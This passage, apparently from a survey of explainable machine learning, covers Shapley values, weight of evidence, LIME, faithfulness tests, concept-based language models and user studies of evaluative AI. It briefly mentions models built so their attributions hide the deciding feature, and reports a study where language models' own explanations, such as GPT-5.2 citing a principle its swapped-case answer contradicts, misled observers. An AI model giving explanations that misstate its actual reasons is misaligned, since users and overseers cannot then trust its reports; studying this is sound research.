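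How much interactions between features matter depends on the model. Bordt and von Luxburg compared four types of classifier on four data sets and found that additive models without interactions were fairly accurate, although on the more complex data sets at least one model with interactions was usually slightly more accurate. Ferrere and colleagues found that single features and pairs of features often accounted for most of the variation in a model's output.

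In *InstaSHAP*, Enouen and Liu (2025) suggest checking a black box's Shapley values by training an additive model on the same data. If the additive model easily matches the black box's accuracy or reproduces its predictions, the Shapley values are generally trustworthy. If it can't, they may obscure interactions between features, as in the paper's experiments on identifying birds in photographs. Matching predictions is the stronger test, because two equally accurate models can rely on different features. But when the check succeeds, the additive model could often replace the black box, as Rudin would recommend.

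### Different baselines, different questions

Weight of evidence and Shapley values can disagree even when the model has no interactions. Suppose a test for a disease can come back negative, inconclusive or positive. The probabilities of these results are 10%, 20% and 70% for people with the disease, and 65%, 30% and 5% for people without it. The table shows the log-odds for a person with an inconclusive result, first in a general population where 1% have the disease and then in a clinic where half do.

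| | General population | Clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Prior log-odds | −4.60 | 0.00 |
| Weight of evidence of the result | −0.41 | −0.41 |
| Average score | −5.77 | +0.19 |
| Shapley value of the result | +0.77 | −0.59 |
| Score (before rounding the entries) | −5.00 | −0.41 |

An inconclusive result is less common among people with the disease than among people without it, so it is weak evidence against the disease in both the general population and the clinic. In the general population, most people get a negative result, which is much stronger evidence against the disease, so a person with an inconclusive result scores above average and the Shapley value is positive. In the clinic, many patients get a positive result, so the same person scores below average and the Shapley value is negative.

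According to Alvarez-Melis and colleagues, the methods differ because weight of evidence measures how probable a finding is under each class, while LIME and SHAP measure how the model's output depends on it. A doctor who wants to know what a test result indicates about a disease needs the weight of evidence, which carries over from the general population to the clinic as long as the test works the same way in both. Someone asking why the program ranked a person above most others needs LIME or SHAP.

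A third possible baseline is a single reference input, whose values fill in the unknown features. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) recommend this version in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*. If the reference patient takes only drug A, the explanation for a patient who takes both drugs gives drug A zero and drug B −2, because the two patients differ only in drug B. A lender could similarly compare a refused applicant with one who only just passed. The choice of reference has to be stated, because a feature with the same value in both cases gets an attribution of zero, however much the model relies on it.

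### Credit for features the model never uses

An attribution that preserves correlations between features can differ from the built-in reasons of even the simplest additive model. In the earlier example of the two hospital forms, the doctor's form receives half the credit, although its built-in reason is zero.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that keeping the correlations between inputs is a mistake about causes. A program's inputs cause its output, whatever causes what in the hospital, so an input's effect should be measured by changing it while holding the others fixed, which breaks the correlations. SHAP's original theory kept them, and its software broke them only as an approximation. They consider the approximation right and the theory wrong, and therefore think that attempts to "improve" the software by restoring the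 correlations made it worse.

Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model on ten features of 442 patients to predict how their diabetes would progress. The model used only body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement, but the other seven features also received credit when the attribution kept the correlations between features. An auditor using such an attribution to check that a model ignores a protected characteristic could wrongly conclude that the model uses it.

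Chen and colleagues see a use for the same property. A model without access to a sensitive characteristic can still depend on it through correlated features, and attributing credit to the missing characteristic can reveal this. They acknowledge that a plain correlation analysis can also find these correlated features. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice as controversial.

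Keeping correlations also makes the attributions depend on which features the analyst includes. When Chen and colleagues added body mass index to the explanation of their mortality model, which did not use it, the other features became less important, although the model had not changed.

The data can distort the result further. One simple method estimates the model's expected output by averaging its output over the cases that share the known values. If every value in a patient's record is unique, any single feature identifies the patient, so whichever feature comes first gets all the credit. Averaging over the orders then gives every feature an equal bar, whatever the model does. Sundararajan and Najmi found that a tiny amount of random noise in the diabetes data could cause this. Counting similar values as matches helps, but the bars then depend on how similar the values have to be.

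Weight of evidence can also give credit to unused features when a second model estimates it for a black box. If people with a high predicted risk tend to have a high body mass index, a high index counts as evidence for a high-risk prediction, even if the black box never received the index as input.

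## Faithfulness: does the explanation match the model?

Defenders of transparent models say that their explanations are exact because the explanation is the computation, while defenders of post-hoc attribution say that theirs are close enough to be useful. Rudin objects that some approximate explanations are wrong, and the people who receive them can't tell which. But approximate explanations have also exposed real faults, such as a classifier that used the word "Posting" to identify atheists. Anyone with access to a model can test an explanation by running the model on altered inputs and comparing the results with the explanation, though it is hard to decide which runs should count as evidence.

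### How researchers measure faithfulness

The most common tests delete features and measure how much the score of the predicted class drops. Researchers call the drop after removing the features named in the explanation comprehensiveness, and the drop after removing all the other features sufficiency. If the explanation names the features that mattered, comprehensiveness should be high and sufficiency low.

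Deletion can produce inputs unlike anything in the training data, such as a photograph full of grey squares. The score may then fall because the input is strange, even if the deleted part was unimportant. Some researchers retrain the model without the feature, but then they are testing a different model.

Other tests check whether an explanation helps to predict the model's behaviour on changed inputs. For example, adding the LIME weights of "Host" and "NNTP" correctly predicted how far the probability would fall without them. When an explanation is in words, an observer reads it and guesses what the model will do on a changed input.

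Researchers can also build a classifier whose reasons they already know and check whether a method recovers them, as Alvarez-Melis and colleagues did for weight of evidence. But a method that succeeds on a simple model may still fail on the complicated ones that need explaining.

### One prediction, three best explanations

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) show in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that these tests can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Their example classifier has four features and gives a probability of 100% when all four are present. Removing one feature at a time lowers the probability by 60, 15, 10 and 5 percentage points. Explanations A, B and C score the four features differently.

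| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores for features 1 to 4 | 60, 15, 10, 5 | 10, 20, 15, 5 | 10, 5, 20, 15 |
| Top two features | 1 and 2 | 2 and 3 | 3 and 4 |
| Typical error in predicting the single drops (lower is better) | **0** | 25 | 26 |
| Drop if only the top two remain (lower is better) | 95 | **65** | 70 |
| Drop if the top two are removed (higher is better) | 70 | 75 | **95** |

Explanation A perfectly predicts how much the probability drops when any single feature is removed. But its top two features alone give a probability of only 5%, so it ranks last on whether the named features are enough for the prediction. Explanation B does best on that test, and Explanation C does best when the top two features are removed.

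The three tests conflict because features interact. If the probability were a sum of one positive term per feature, an explanation listing those terms would score best on all three. The tests therefore tend to agree for additive models and disagree for the models whose explanations are hardest to check by eye.

Shanklin and colleagues sort eight published measures of faithfulness into three groups. One group tests whether the scores predict changes in the output, another tests whether disturbing the named features changes the output, and the third tests whether the named features can sustain the prediction without the others. They argue that there is no single correct measure, because a list of scored features could mean either that the prediction depends on those features or that those features are enough to produce it. The right reading depends on the purpose of the explanation.

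A lender's refusal notice based on Shapley values can omit the largest effect in the model. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed comparing a refused applicant with an approved reference profile and naming the factors with the largest Shapley values. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of available credit together add 4 to the log-odds of default, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each on its own. The Shapley rule splits the 4 equally, so each factor in the pair gets 2, and a notice with two reasons lists late payments and inquiries.

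But correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the credit use figure was a clerical error, the applicant would have no reason to check it. Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would solve this case, but it would bring back the "1 OR 1" problem whenever either of two faults alone triggers the same penalty.

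### Disagreement between methods and between runs

Attribution methods often disagree about a single prediction. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2024), Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues interviewed data scientists about what they count as disagreement, and turned the answers into measures such as the overlap between two methods' top features and whether the features have the same order and signs. They compared six methods, including LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, on four data sets covering tables, text and images. The methods frequently disagreed, and data scientists who had to choose between conflicting explanations often relied on improvised rules of thumb.

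Different methods can produce different explanations of the same model without any of them being wrong, since they can measure different things. That reason does not apply when two runs of the same method disagree. This can happen with LIME because it chooses its altered copies of the input at random.

Conti, Daka and colleagues (September 2026), in *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence*, ran LIME and SHAP repeatedly on 50 cases from each of four data sets. From each run they kept the smallest set of features that accounted for 80% of the total absolute attribution, and compared it with the set they got by averaging all the runs for that case. The table shows the number of cases, out of 50, in which every run produced the same set as the average.

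| Data set | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 5 | 50 |
| Heart disease | 11 | 25 |
| Mobile phone prices | 0 | 41 |
| Customer churn | 5 | 50 |

In total, LIME was fully consistent in 21 of 200 cases and SHAP in 166. In five of the mobile phone cases, no LIME run matched the average.

The criterion is strict, because one swapped minor feature counts as a failure. Conti and colleagues therefore also use weight of evidence to grade the cases in between. Their hypothesis is that the feature set from the average is correct, and the evidence is how often the runs reproduce it. Most weights were positive, which they read as a sign that both methods are internally consistent.

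That reading is lenient, because an explanation can pass even if it changes in nine runs out of ten. For a set of four features, the starting probability is 1/16, the chance of getting four heads in a row. If only one run in ten reproduces the set, the log-odds rise from −2.71 to −2.20, so the weight of evidence is positive.

A stable method is not necessarily faithful. SHAP's results hardly varied in these experiments because its calculation was almost deterministic, and a method that returned the same list for every patient would be perfectly stable.

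Researchers have also built models whose attributions conceal the feature that decides their predictions.

### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Some attributions can't answer certain questions even when the calculation is perfect. Blair Bilodeau, Natasha Jaques, Pang Wei Koh and Been Kim proved this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024). They show that attributions may do no better than random guessing at telling a user how a model behaves near an input. The result depends on these conditions:

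- The method is complete, meaning that its scores add up to the difference from a baseline, as the Shapley axiom of efficiency requires.
- The method is linear, as the additivity axiom requires.
- The model comes from a class flexible enough to bend sharply near the input, which includes ordinary neural networks.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients are complete and linear. Standard LIME is not complete, so the theorem does not cover it.

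A model with one feature shows how a complete attribution can fail to reveal the model's behavior near an input. Suppose a lender's model gives a score of 0 to an applicant who earns $30,000, the baseline, and 1 to an applicant who earns $50,000. A complete method must attribute the whole difference, +1, to the second applicant's income. It would give the same attribution for a model whose score rises steadily with income and for one whose score peaks at $45,000 and is falling by $50,000, even though a small pay rise would lower the applicant's score in the second model. If the method is also linear, the argument extends to models with several features.

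The theorem concerns what can happen within a flexible class of models, so it does not show that attributions fail for most trained models. For a linear model, they do show which way a small change in a feature moves the output. They also still explain how the applicant's output differs from the baseline. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the practical question precisely and then running the model to answer it. For example, the lender can enter a higher income to find out whether a pay rise would help.

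### Better baselines and direct checks

Defenders of attribution can reply that many failures come from poor settings. LIME, for example, gives more stable results when it uses more copies. When Conti and colleagues increased the number from 100 to 5,000 for four types of model trained on the diabetes data, the sets that no run had reproduced became much rarer.

A better baseline also makes the comparison more relevant. For refusal notices, Shanklin and colleagues favour a reference profile close to the approval boundary. The Wells Fargo researchers allowed for this, but their own example used one at a favourable 75th percentile on every feature. A complete and linear method is still subject to the theorem, whatever the baseline.

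Another reply is to treat an attribution as a hypothesis and test it. Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) automate this in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*. In their system, FAX, a language model drafts an explanation with the help of SHAP and other tools. It then splits the draft into claims and tests the doubtful ones by running the model being explained on edited inputs, with up to three tests per claim. It keeps the claims that pass, removes or rewrites those that fail, and leaves out the undecided ones or marks them as uncertain.

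FAX was tested on programs that play the survival game Crafter, choosing an action for each situation. A draft explanation might be that a program made a stone pickaxe to get iron. FAX can remove the iron from the scene and check whether the program still makes the pickaxe.

To score an explanation, a language model uses it to make five predictions, each about what the program will do after a particular change to the scene. The researchers then run the program to see which predictions come true. The average scores on 41 questions about three programs with different goals were as follows.

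| Method | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| FAX | 46% |
| Raw output of the explanation tools | 20% |
| FAX without the checks | 17% |
| FAX with general reflection instead of the checks | 18% |

General reflection, in which the language model reviewed its draft without testing it, brought no clear benefit, so the improvement came from running the program. With the checks, the language model had to process 2.6 times as much text.

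The 46% is not the share of true statements in the explanations. The predictions come from each explanation's own claims, so an explanation that makes only simple claims gets easier tests. Kim and colleagues also used the same family of language models throughout and did not test whether people could make better predictions.

A problem with prediction tests is that an explanation can score well by describing the task correctly, even if nobody has examined the model. On three familiar data sets, about diabetes, credit and reoffending, random guessing would score 50% and FAX scored 70%. A language model with no explanation tools scored 74%, probably because it could guess how a sensible classifier would treat such cases.

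### Proving that some features are enough

Logic-based explanations are proved rather than estimated. In *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (2019), Alexey Ignatiev, Nina Narodytska and Joao Marques-Silva look for a set of feature values that guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. The set is minimal, so removing any value from it breaks the guarantee.

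We can do this by hand for the RiskSLIM recidivism card, on which a 22-year-old with two prior arrests scored 2. Suppose the card predicts an arrest whenever the probability is above 50%, which requires a score of at least 2. Being 22 and having at least two prior arrests guarantees that score, because the remaining rows can only add points. Neither fact is enough alone, because a 22-year-old with no prior arrests scores 1, which corresponds to a probability of exactly 50%, and a 45-year-old with two prior arrests can score 0.

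The method also resolves the case of the two decision trees that refuse a loan for different reasons. The applicant has no steady income and a recent default, either of which guarantees refusal. Each fact is therefore a minimal explanation, and both explanations are correct for both trees because the proof depends only on the model's outputs.

Programs can find a minimal sufficient set quickly for decision trees and naive Bayes, but the search becomes very hard for large neural networks. The proof that a set is sufficient has to cover every combination of the other features, including impossible ones such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience, which can make the sets needlessly long. One prediction may also have a great many minimal sets. Finally, a sufficient set shows that the opposing evidence could not change the outcome, but not what that evidence was or how strong it was.

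### Exact sums over opaque parts

Built-in explanations are often exact for only part of a model, so the claim that they are exact also needs testing. A prototype network adds up its similarity scores exactly, but nobody can read how it calculated the similarity between two patches. An argument graph combines the strengths of its arguments by an exact rule, but a language model supplied the starting strengths without justification.

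Steerling-8B, the most ambitious attempt to build reasons into a large model, has the same structure. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), published by the company Guide Labs in August, describes the model, which has about eight billion parameters, or learned numbers. A language model is a classifier in the sense that it scores every token, or piece of text, that could fill a given position.

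Madsen and colleagues set two conditions for a faithful attribution. Agreement means that the attribution predicts what will happen when someone changes the input or an internal part of the model. If the predicted change in a token's score is Δ̂ and the observed change is Δ, then

|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ

where ξ is the error that the user is willing to tolerate. Validity means that training has prepared the model for the change. Deleting a word fails this condition if the model has never seen a text with a gap in it.

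To meet the validity condition, Steerling is trained to fill in masked tokens. The mask therefore represents missing information in training, and Integrated Gradients can use it as the baseline for measuring each word's influence. This helps only partly, because Integrated Gradients also runs the model on blends of the mask and the word, and training includes only masks and whole words.

For agreement, the designers route each prediction through concepts:

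1. Before training, a separate system labels passages of the training text with more than 33,000 concepts, which range from broad topics to tone.
2. A neural network turns the text around each position into a long list of numbers.
3. A concept module estimates how active each labelled concept is, along with many unlabelled concepts that the model has learned for itself. Each active concept contributes its own list of numbers.
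4. Whatever the concepts do not account for goes into a remainder.
5. The last layer turns the total into scores by weighted addition, so that

token's score = labelled concepts + unlabelled concepts + remainder

At most 32 labelled and 128 unlabelled concepts contribute at each position. Each contribution can be positive or negative, so the terms of the sum are reasons for and against the token.

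The sum is exact by construction because the remainder is defined as whatever is left over, so it would be exact even if the concepts contributed nothing. The concepts' share of the total is more informative. In the final base model, they account for an average of 87.6% of the total size of the three parts. This includes unlabelled concepts, so the share from concepts with readable names is smaller.

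The names are also imperfect. In one test, people saw lists of words typical of 100 concepts, without the names. In 55% of responses they recognised an idea, and in 17% they judged the list incoherent. In a second test, with 34 concepts, people rated how well various names fitted the words on a scale from 1 to 5. The system's names averaged 3.98 and names written by other people averaged 3.50. These ratings support the names as summaries of the word lists, but do not show that the trained model uses a concept only for what its name describes. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept called "sports" that also carries hidden information about gender. The label would then be misleading even though the sum was still right.

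The network that detects the concepts remains a black box, and Steerling's designers do not claim that the whole model is understandable. Steerling can show how much a concept raised a token's score, but not how the network detected the concept in the text.

Steerling is also weaker than most models of its size. It averages 51.6% on seven standard benchmarks, while six open models released between 2023 and early 2025 range from 48.2% to 67.3%, with a mean of 57.8%. Training those models took 2 to 16 times as much computing power, so the gap cannot be attributed to the concepts alone.

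Madsen and colleagues made a fairer comparison by training smaller models with and without the concept module on the same data. They conclude that the module reduces performance by a small amount that stays fixed as models grow. However, the module makes up about 89% of the smallest models and only 4% of Steerling, which handicaps the smallest models and makes the improvement with size look steeper than it otherwise would.

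### Asking the model to explain itself

An ordinary language model can also explain its answers in words. Nothing forces these explanations to match the model's computation, but they may still be informative. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) measured whether these explanations help an observer predict what the model will do next.

The researchers gave 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, yes-or-no questions based on seven data sets. One question, for example, described a patient and asked whether the patient had heart disease. Other models then predicted each model's answer to a second question that differed from the first in one or two features. They made these predictions both with and without the model's explanation of its first answer. The test used 7,000 pairs of questions. Comparing predictions made with and without the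 explanation removes much of the advantage that general knowledge gave in the tests of FAX.

The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieves:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 80%, the gain is a third of the possible improvement (0.10/0.30). The gains ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%, so every model's explanations helped on average. In absolute terms, accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points.

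Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predicting models got the second answer wrong after reading it. Between 5% and 15% of the explanations met this definition, depending on the model. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving so that it killed four women. It chose not to swerve, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

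An explanation might help because it is sensible, regardless of which model wrote it. To test this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from another company's model that had given the same answer. The gains fell only slightly, from 30.2–35.9% to 28.0–33.2% depending on the model family, so most of the benefit did not depend on a model explaining its own answer. The remaining advantage of 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points suggests that a model's explanations draw on some information about how it made its decisions, contrary to the view that they draw on none.

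These are averages over simple questions with no obvious incentive for misleading explanations. The gain was 42.8% on diabetes cases but only 6.0% on moral dilemmas. A bank or hospital that has to justify one decision would learn little from an average.

### From the model to the world

Even a perfectly faithful explanation describes only the model. Scientists often train a model on data about brains, proteins or economies, explain its predictions, and treat the explanation as a discovery about the subject. Oh and Jin (2026) criticise this last step in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*.

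Accuracy tests compare a model's predictions with actual outcomes, and faithfulness tests compare an explanation with the model. Oh and Jin point out that neither compares how the model reaches its answers with how the world produces the outcomes. Even a model that is always right and perfectly explained could reach its answers in a way that doesn't match how the outcomes come about.

A model might predict storms accurately from falling barometer readings, and a faithful explanation would name the reading as the reason for the prediction. But holding the barometer's needle in place would not stop a storm. Transparent models have the same limitation, because the exact weight a model gives the barometer reading does not show what causes storms.

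Oh and Jin accept that explanations can suggest hypotheses, if scientists support them with independent theory, evidence from better-understood systems or experiments on the phenomenon itself. For example, doctors could make sense of the pneumonia model's asthma term only because they knew how hospitals treated patients with asthma.

Conti and colleagues produced the same gap in artificial data. Three features determined the class, and seven others were mixtures of those three with varying amounts of random noise. When there was little noise, a random forest relied heavily on the mixtures. LIME's top three features then matched the forest's ranking much better than they matched the three true features, so the explanations were more faithful to the forest than accurate about the data. When noise made up 50% to 70% of each mixture, LIME's top three matched the true features better than they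 matched the forest's ranking. At 65% noise, this difference shrank when they focused LIME on copies closer to the original input.

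## Clarity: what people understand and decide

An explanation can match the model exactly and still not help the reader. Researchers measure clarity by whether people read the explanation correctly, whether they learn to predict what the model will do, and whether they make better decisions. Success on one measure does not guarantee success on the others. The *Titanic* balance sheet, for example, is easy to read but misleading about women in third class.

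### Reading the charts

Alvarez-Melis and colleagues watched ten machine learning practitioners use their weight-of-evidence charts. The participants worked through a 40-minute tutorial, then thought aloud while answering questions about the random forest that assigns news articles to sections. On a scale from 0 to 7, they rated their prior familiarity with weight of evidence at 0.9 on average, and with log-odds ratios at 3.2.

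Seven of the ten participants struggled with prior probabilities and spent a third of their tutorial time on them. Most ended up ignoring the priors or using them incorrectly. They still gave correct answers to later questions that depended on priors, perhaps because they could read the resulting class probabilities off the display. Giving the prior its own line may therefore help people reach the right answer even if they can't explain what a prior is.

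Some participants confused negative weights with negative feature values, and two gave wrong answers as a result. The two are easy to confuse because a negative value can have a positive weight. For example, one feature is an article's emotional tone, which is negative for a gloomy article. If gloomy articles are more common in world news than elsewhere, that negative value has a positive weight for "world".

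Seven of the ten participants correctly answered the questions about how the model ruled out classes step by step. Those who spent longer on the tutorial tended to do better, although they may also have been more careful. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether weight of evidence is clearer than other kinds of explanation.

*Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) compared two kinds of explanation. The researchers gave data scientists either an additive model with its own curves or SHAP charts of a boosted-tree model. Both models predicted whether an American earned more than $50,000 a year, and the researchers had planted faults in the data. For instance, they changed the recorded age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age, so the predicted chance of a high income jumped at that age.

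In the first part of the study, eleven data scientists explored the data and answered questions about it. Four noticed something odd about age 38, and only one noticed that "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt." were the same category under three names. Even so, they rated their confidence in their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7 on average. One participant with the additive model saw the jump at 38 and accepted it: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." The fault was visible in the curve, much as it was in the asthma term of the pneumonia model, but the participant took it for a fact about incomes.

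The second part was a survey of 197 data scientists. Those with the additive model answered more factual questions about the charts correctly than those with SHAP, felt more confident and reported less mental effort. About half the participants saw sabotaged charts, in which the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared most important. These participants had less confidence in the model, and those with the additive model ended up more sceptical than those with SHAP. But the group as a whole rated the model about as ready for use as the other participants did. Only 18% of all participants gave it a low rating for readiness.

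These results favour built-in reasons, but the two groups saw different models as well as different charts. Kaur and colleagues would have preferred to use one additive model for both groups, but computing its SHAP values took too long. Both charts could then have shown the same numbers, and any difference in understanding would have come from the charts' design.

### Predicting the model and catching its mistakes

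A person who understands a model should be able to predict its output and notice when it goes wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested both abilities in four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated the prices of apartments in New York. The model predicted prices rather than classes, but it was a weighted sum of features, like the transparent classifiers in earlier sections.

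All participants with a model saw the same apartments and predictions. Some also saw the model's formula, while for others the model was a black box. The model used either two features or eight. For each apartment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its actual prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price.

People who saw the two-feature formula were best at predicting the model's output. However, they did not follow the model's predictions more closely than people who had the eight-feature black box, although the model was more accurate than the participants.

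The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model greatly overestimated their prices. People who could see the model's formula corrected these mistakes less than people who could not, even though transparency should have been most useful in these cases.

The most likely reason is that the formula distracted people from the apartment itself. In the third experiment, participants estimated each price before they saw the model, and those who could see the formula then corrected the model's mistakes better than in the first two experiments. In the fourth, a note pointing out the unusual layouts to some participants almost eliminated the formula's disadvantage. A later analysis of the first two experiments also supports this explanation. The group that saw all eight features and their weights did worst at predicting the model's output, following its advice and estimating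 prices.

A display could apply these findings by asking for the user's own judgment first and flagging unusual inputs. Neither step requires changing the model or its explanation.

### Evidence without a recommendation

Computer scientist Tim Miller thinks the problem starts when a system recommends a decision. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023), he imagines two friends with excellent judgment. Bluster always tells you what the right decision is, even when unsure, and then defends it. Prudence asks what you are considering and gives you the evidence for and against it. Miller argues that most explainable AI works like Bluster and should work more like Prudence.

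He begins with the case where the user disagrees with the system. When a system recommends a diagnosis and gives reasons for it, a doctor can only accept or dismiss the recommendation. If she suspects another disease, the system gives her little help. It may explain why it did not choose that disease, but the explanation still supports its own answer and omits any evidence for hers.

People who have just seen a recommendation also tend to fixate on it and look for evidence that supports it. Miller cites experiments in which most people hardly engaged with explanations, and others in which people felt they understood explanations that contained no useful information. *Engaging with AI* (2025) reports that people often accepted AI suggestions without thinking them through. This can lead to over-reliance, which means following the AI when it is wrong. People who distrust the AI make the opposite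 mistake, under-reliance, and reject its advice when it is right.

Finally, Miller argues that explaining a recommendation doesn't address what the decision-maker needs to know. A doctor wants to know what is wrong with the patient, but the explanation covers why a program predicted flu. According to the research on expert judgment he cites, experienced people use intuition to narrow the possibilities to a few and then examine each one. Good decision-makers look for evidence against their favourite as well as for it.

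Miller therefore proposes evaluative AI, which works like Prudence and leaves the decision to the user. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues, 2026) describes Miller's example of a system for diagnosing skin cancer. The system filters out unlikely conditions, lists several plausible ones, such as melanoma and basal cell carcinoma, and gives the evidence for and against each. The user decides which to explore. Miller intends this approach for medium- or high-stakes decisions that a person has time to consider and must answer for, which excludes uses such as spam filtering.

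Classifiers that compute reasons for and against every class can supply this evidence directly, and argument graphs might also supply it. Even without a recommendation, anyone can see which option the model favours if that option has mostly positive bars and the others have mostly negative ones. If the model is wrong, the evidence will also be misleading.

People may also dislike the extra work. Miller describes earlier experiments that made people think for themselves, for example by asking for a decision before showing the recommendation. These measures slightly reduced over-reliance but did not significantly improve performance, and participants liked them least. But when Miller surveyed the audience at a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster. The survey recorded stated preferences and did not test which friend leads people to better decisions.

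### House prices: fewer errors copied from the AI

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, ran the first controlled test. They asked 302 people to judge whether a house's price was low, medium or high, using six features such as its age and location. A naive Bayes classifier supplied weights of evidence. One group saw its prediction and the evidence for that prediction, a second saw the same evidence without the prediction, and a third, the evaluative group, saw the evidence for and against all three prices. Everyone judged twelve houses, chosen so that the classifier was wrong about six.

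Participants divided 100 points among the three prices. The researchers graded their answers with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability a person gives an answer and the outcome (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong). Lower scores are better. An answer given with 80% confidence scores 0.04 if right and 0.64 if wrong.

| | Prediction and evidence | Evidence only, prediction hidden | Evidence for all three prices |
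|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
| Same answer as the AI when it was wrong | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Different answer from the AI when it was right | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| Time for the task (minutes) | 17.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 |

The evaluative group had significantly better Brier scores than both other groups and took about as long. It was also better at telling good advice from bad. Its members agreed with the AI in 75.6% of the cases where it was right and 53.3% of those where it was wrong, a gap of 22 percentage points, compared with 8 in the group that saw the prediction and 5 in the group that saw only the evidence.

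All three groups still had worse Brier scores than the 0.25 a person would get by always giving their answer 50% confidence, partly because the AI misled them on half of the houses.

Le and colleagues then asked 95 new participants to explain their choices in writing. For ten of the twelve houses, the evaluative group cited the evidence more often than the other groups did. People who saw evidence without a prediction mostly relied on the features of the house instead, apparently because they couldn't tell which price the evidence was about.

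Reasons can match the classifier's computation and still mislead people, as they did for one house. All the evidence about a medium price supported it, and there was strong evidence against a high price. Everyone in the evaluative group chose "medium", but the correct answer was "high".

### Incomes: no improvement

A second test found no benefit. In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, Kornowicz (2024) asked 375 people in Germany to estimate the probability that a person earned more than the median income. Each participant judged four people from 20 characteristics, such as age, education and part-time work, and could earn up to £6 for accuracy. The AI was a logistic regression, and Kornowicz used SHAP to divide the characteristics into evidence for and against a high income. Bar charts had confused people in a pretest, so a language model also described the evidence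 in words.

| Group | Brier score | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation only | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence only | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evaluative AI (evidence behind two buttons) | 0.230 | 52 |

The differences in the Brier score were not statistically significant. A small benefit or harm remains possible, because individual scores varied a great deal with only four estimates per person, and Kornowicz had planned the sample to detect a medium-sized effect. All three groups with evidence were significantly slower than the two without it.

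People in the evaluative group had to click to see the evidence, and only 63% opened it in every round. When asked how they had decided, people with no AI mentioned 3.1 characteristics on average, compared with 1.6 in the evaluative group. Kornowicz suggests people with an AI had left some of the thinking to it. If so, showing people evidence without a recommendation did not prevent the passivity Miller wanted to avoid.

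### The same accuracy with different errors

Two groups can be equally accurate and still make different mistakes. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, March 2026) reports an experiment that separates how well people judge a case from how much evidence they require. Participants saw 16 words and judged whether a given theme connected some of them, a task the researchers compare to deciding whether a suspect matches the evidence.

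Their method comes from signal detection theory. H is the hit rate, the share of real themes that a person accepts, and F is the false alarm rate, the share of false themes that the person accepts. Z converts each rate into standard deviations on a bell curve:

sensitivity = Z(H) − Z(F)

threshold = −½ × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Suppose a person accepts 80% of real themes and 20% of false ones. Her sensitivity is 1.68 and her threshold is 0. If her threshold falls by 0.34 and her sensitivity stays the same, she accepts 88% of real themes and 31% of false ones. With equal numbers of real and false themes, her accuracy falls only from 80% to 79%, but she accepts about 50% more false themes.

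The analysis covered 290 people in five groups, and the AI's suggestions were right 70% of the time. The table compares each group's threshold with that of people who had no AI.

| Group | Change in threshold |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | −0.19 |
| Recommendation and explanation | −0.34 |
| Recommendation and tools to explore alternatives | −0.21 |
| Evidence without a recommendation | −0.09 (not significant) |

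Accuracy and sensitivity did not differ significantly between the groups, but the threshold was lower in all three groups with a recommendation. The estimated drop was largest when the AI's recommendation came with an explanation. People who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but their knowledge did not affect the threshold.

Benk and Miller call the shift a hidden bias, but a lower threshold was not obviously worse. The baseline threshold was 1.16, so participants were reluctant to accept a theme, and the recommendations moved them closer to an even balance. Whether that is good depends on how much harm each kind of error does. A lower threshold is dangerous when a false match could send someone to prison, but it may be desirable in screening for a treatable disease. The evidence that evaluative AI avoids the shift is also weak. Its estimated effect was −0.09, compared with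 −0.19 for a plain recommendation, each with a standard error of 0.06.

### Reporting illegal posts

In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) report the largest benefit of evaluative AI so far, from a study in which they deliberately gave people bad advice. They asked 450 people in Germany to review a simulated social media feed with ten harmless posts and two illegal ones. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to let users report illegal content and explain why it is illegal, so participants had to choose the law that each illegal post broke, such as the ban on inciting hatred, and write their reasons.

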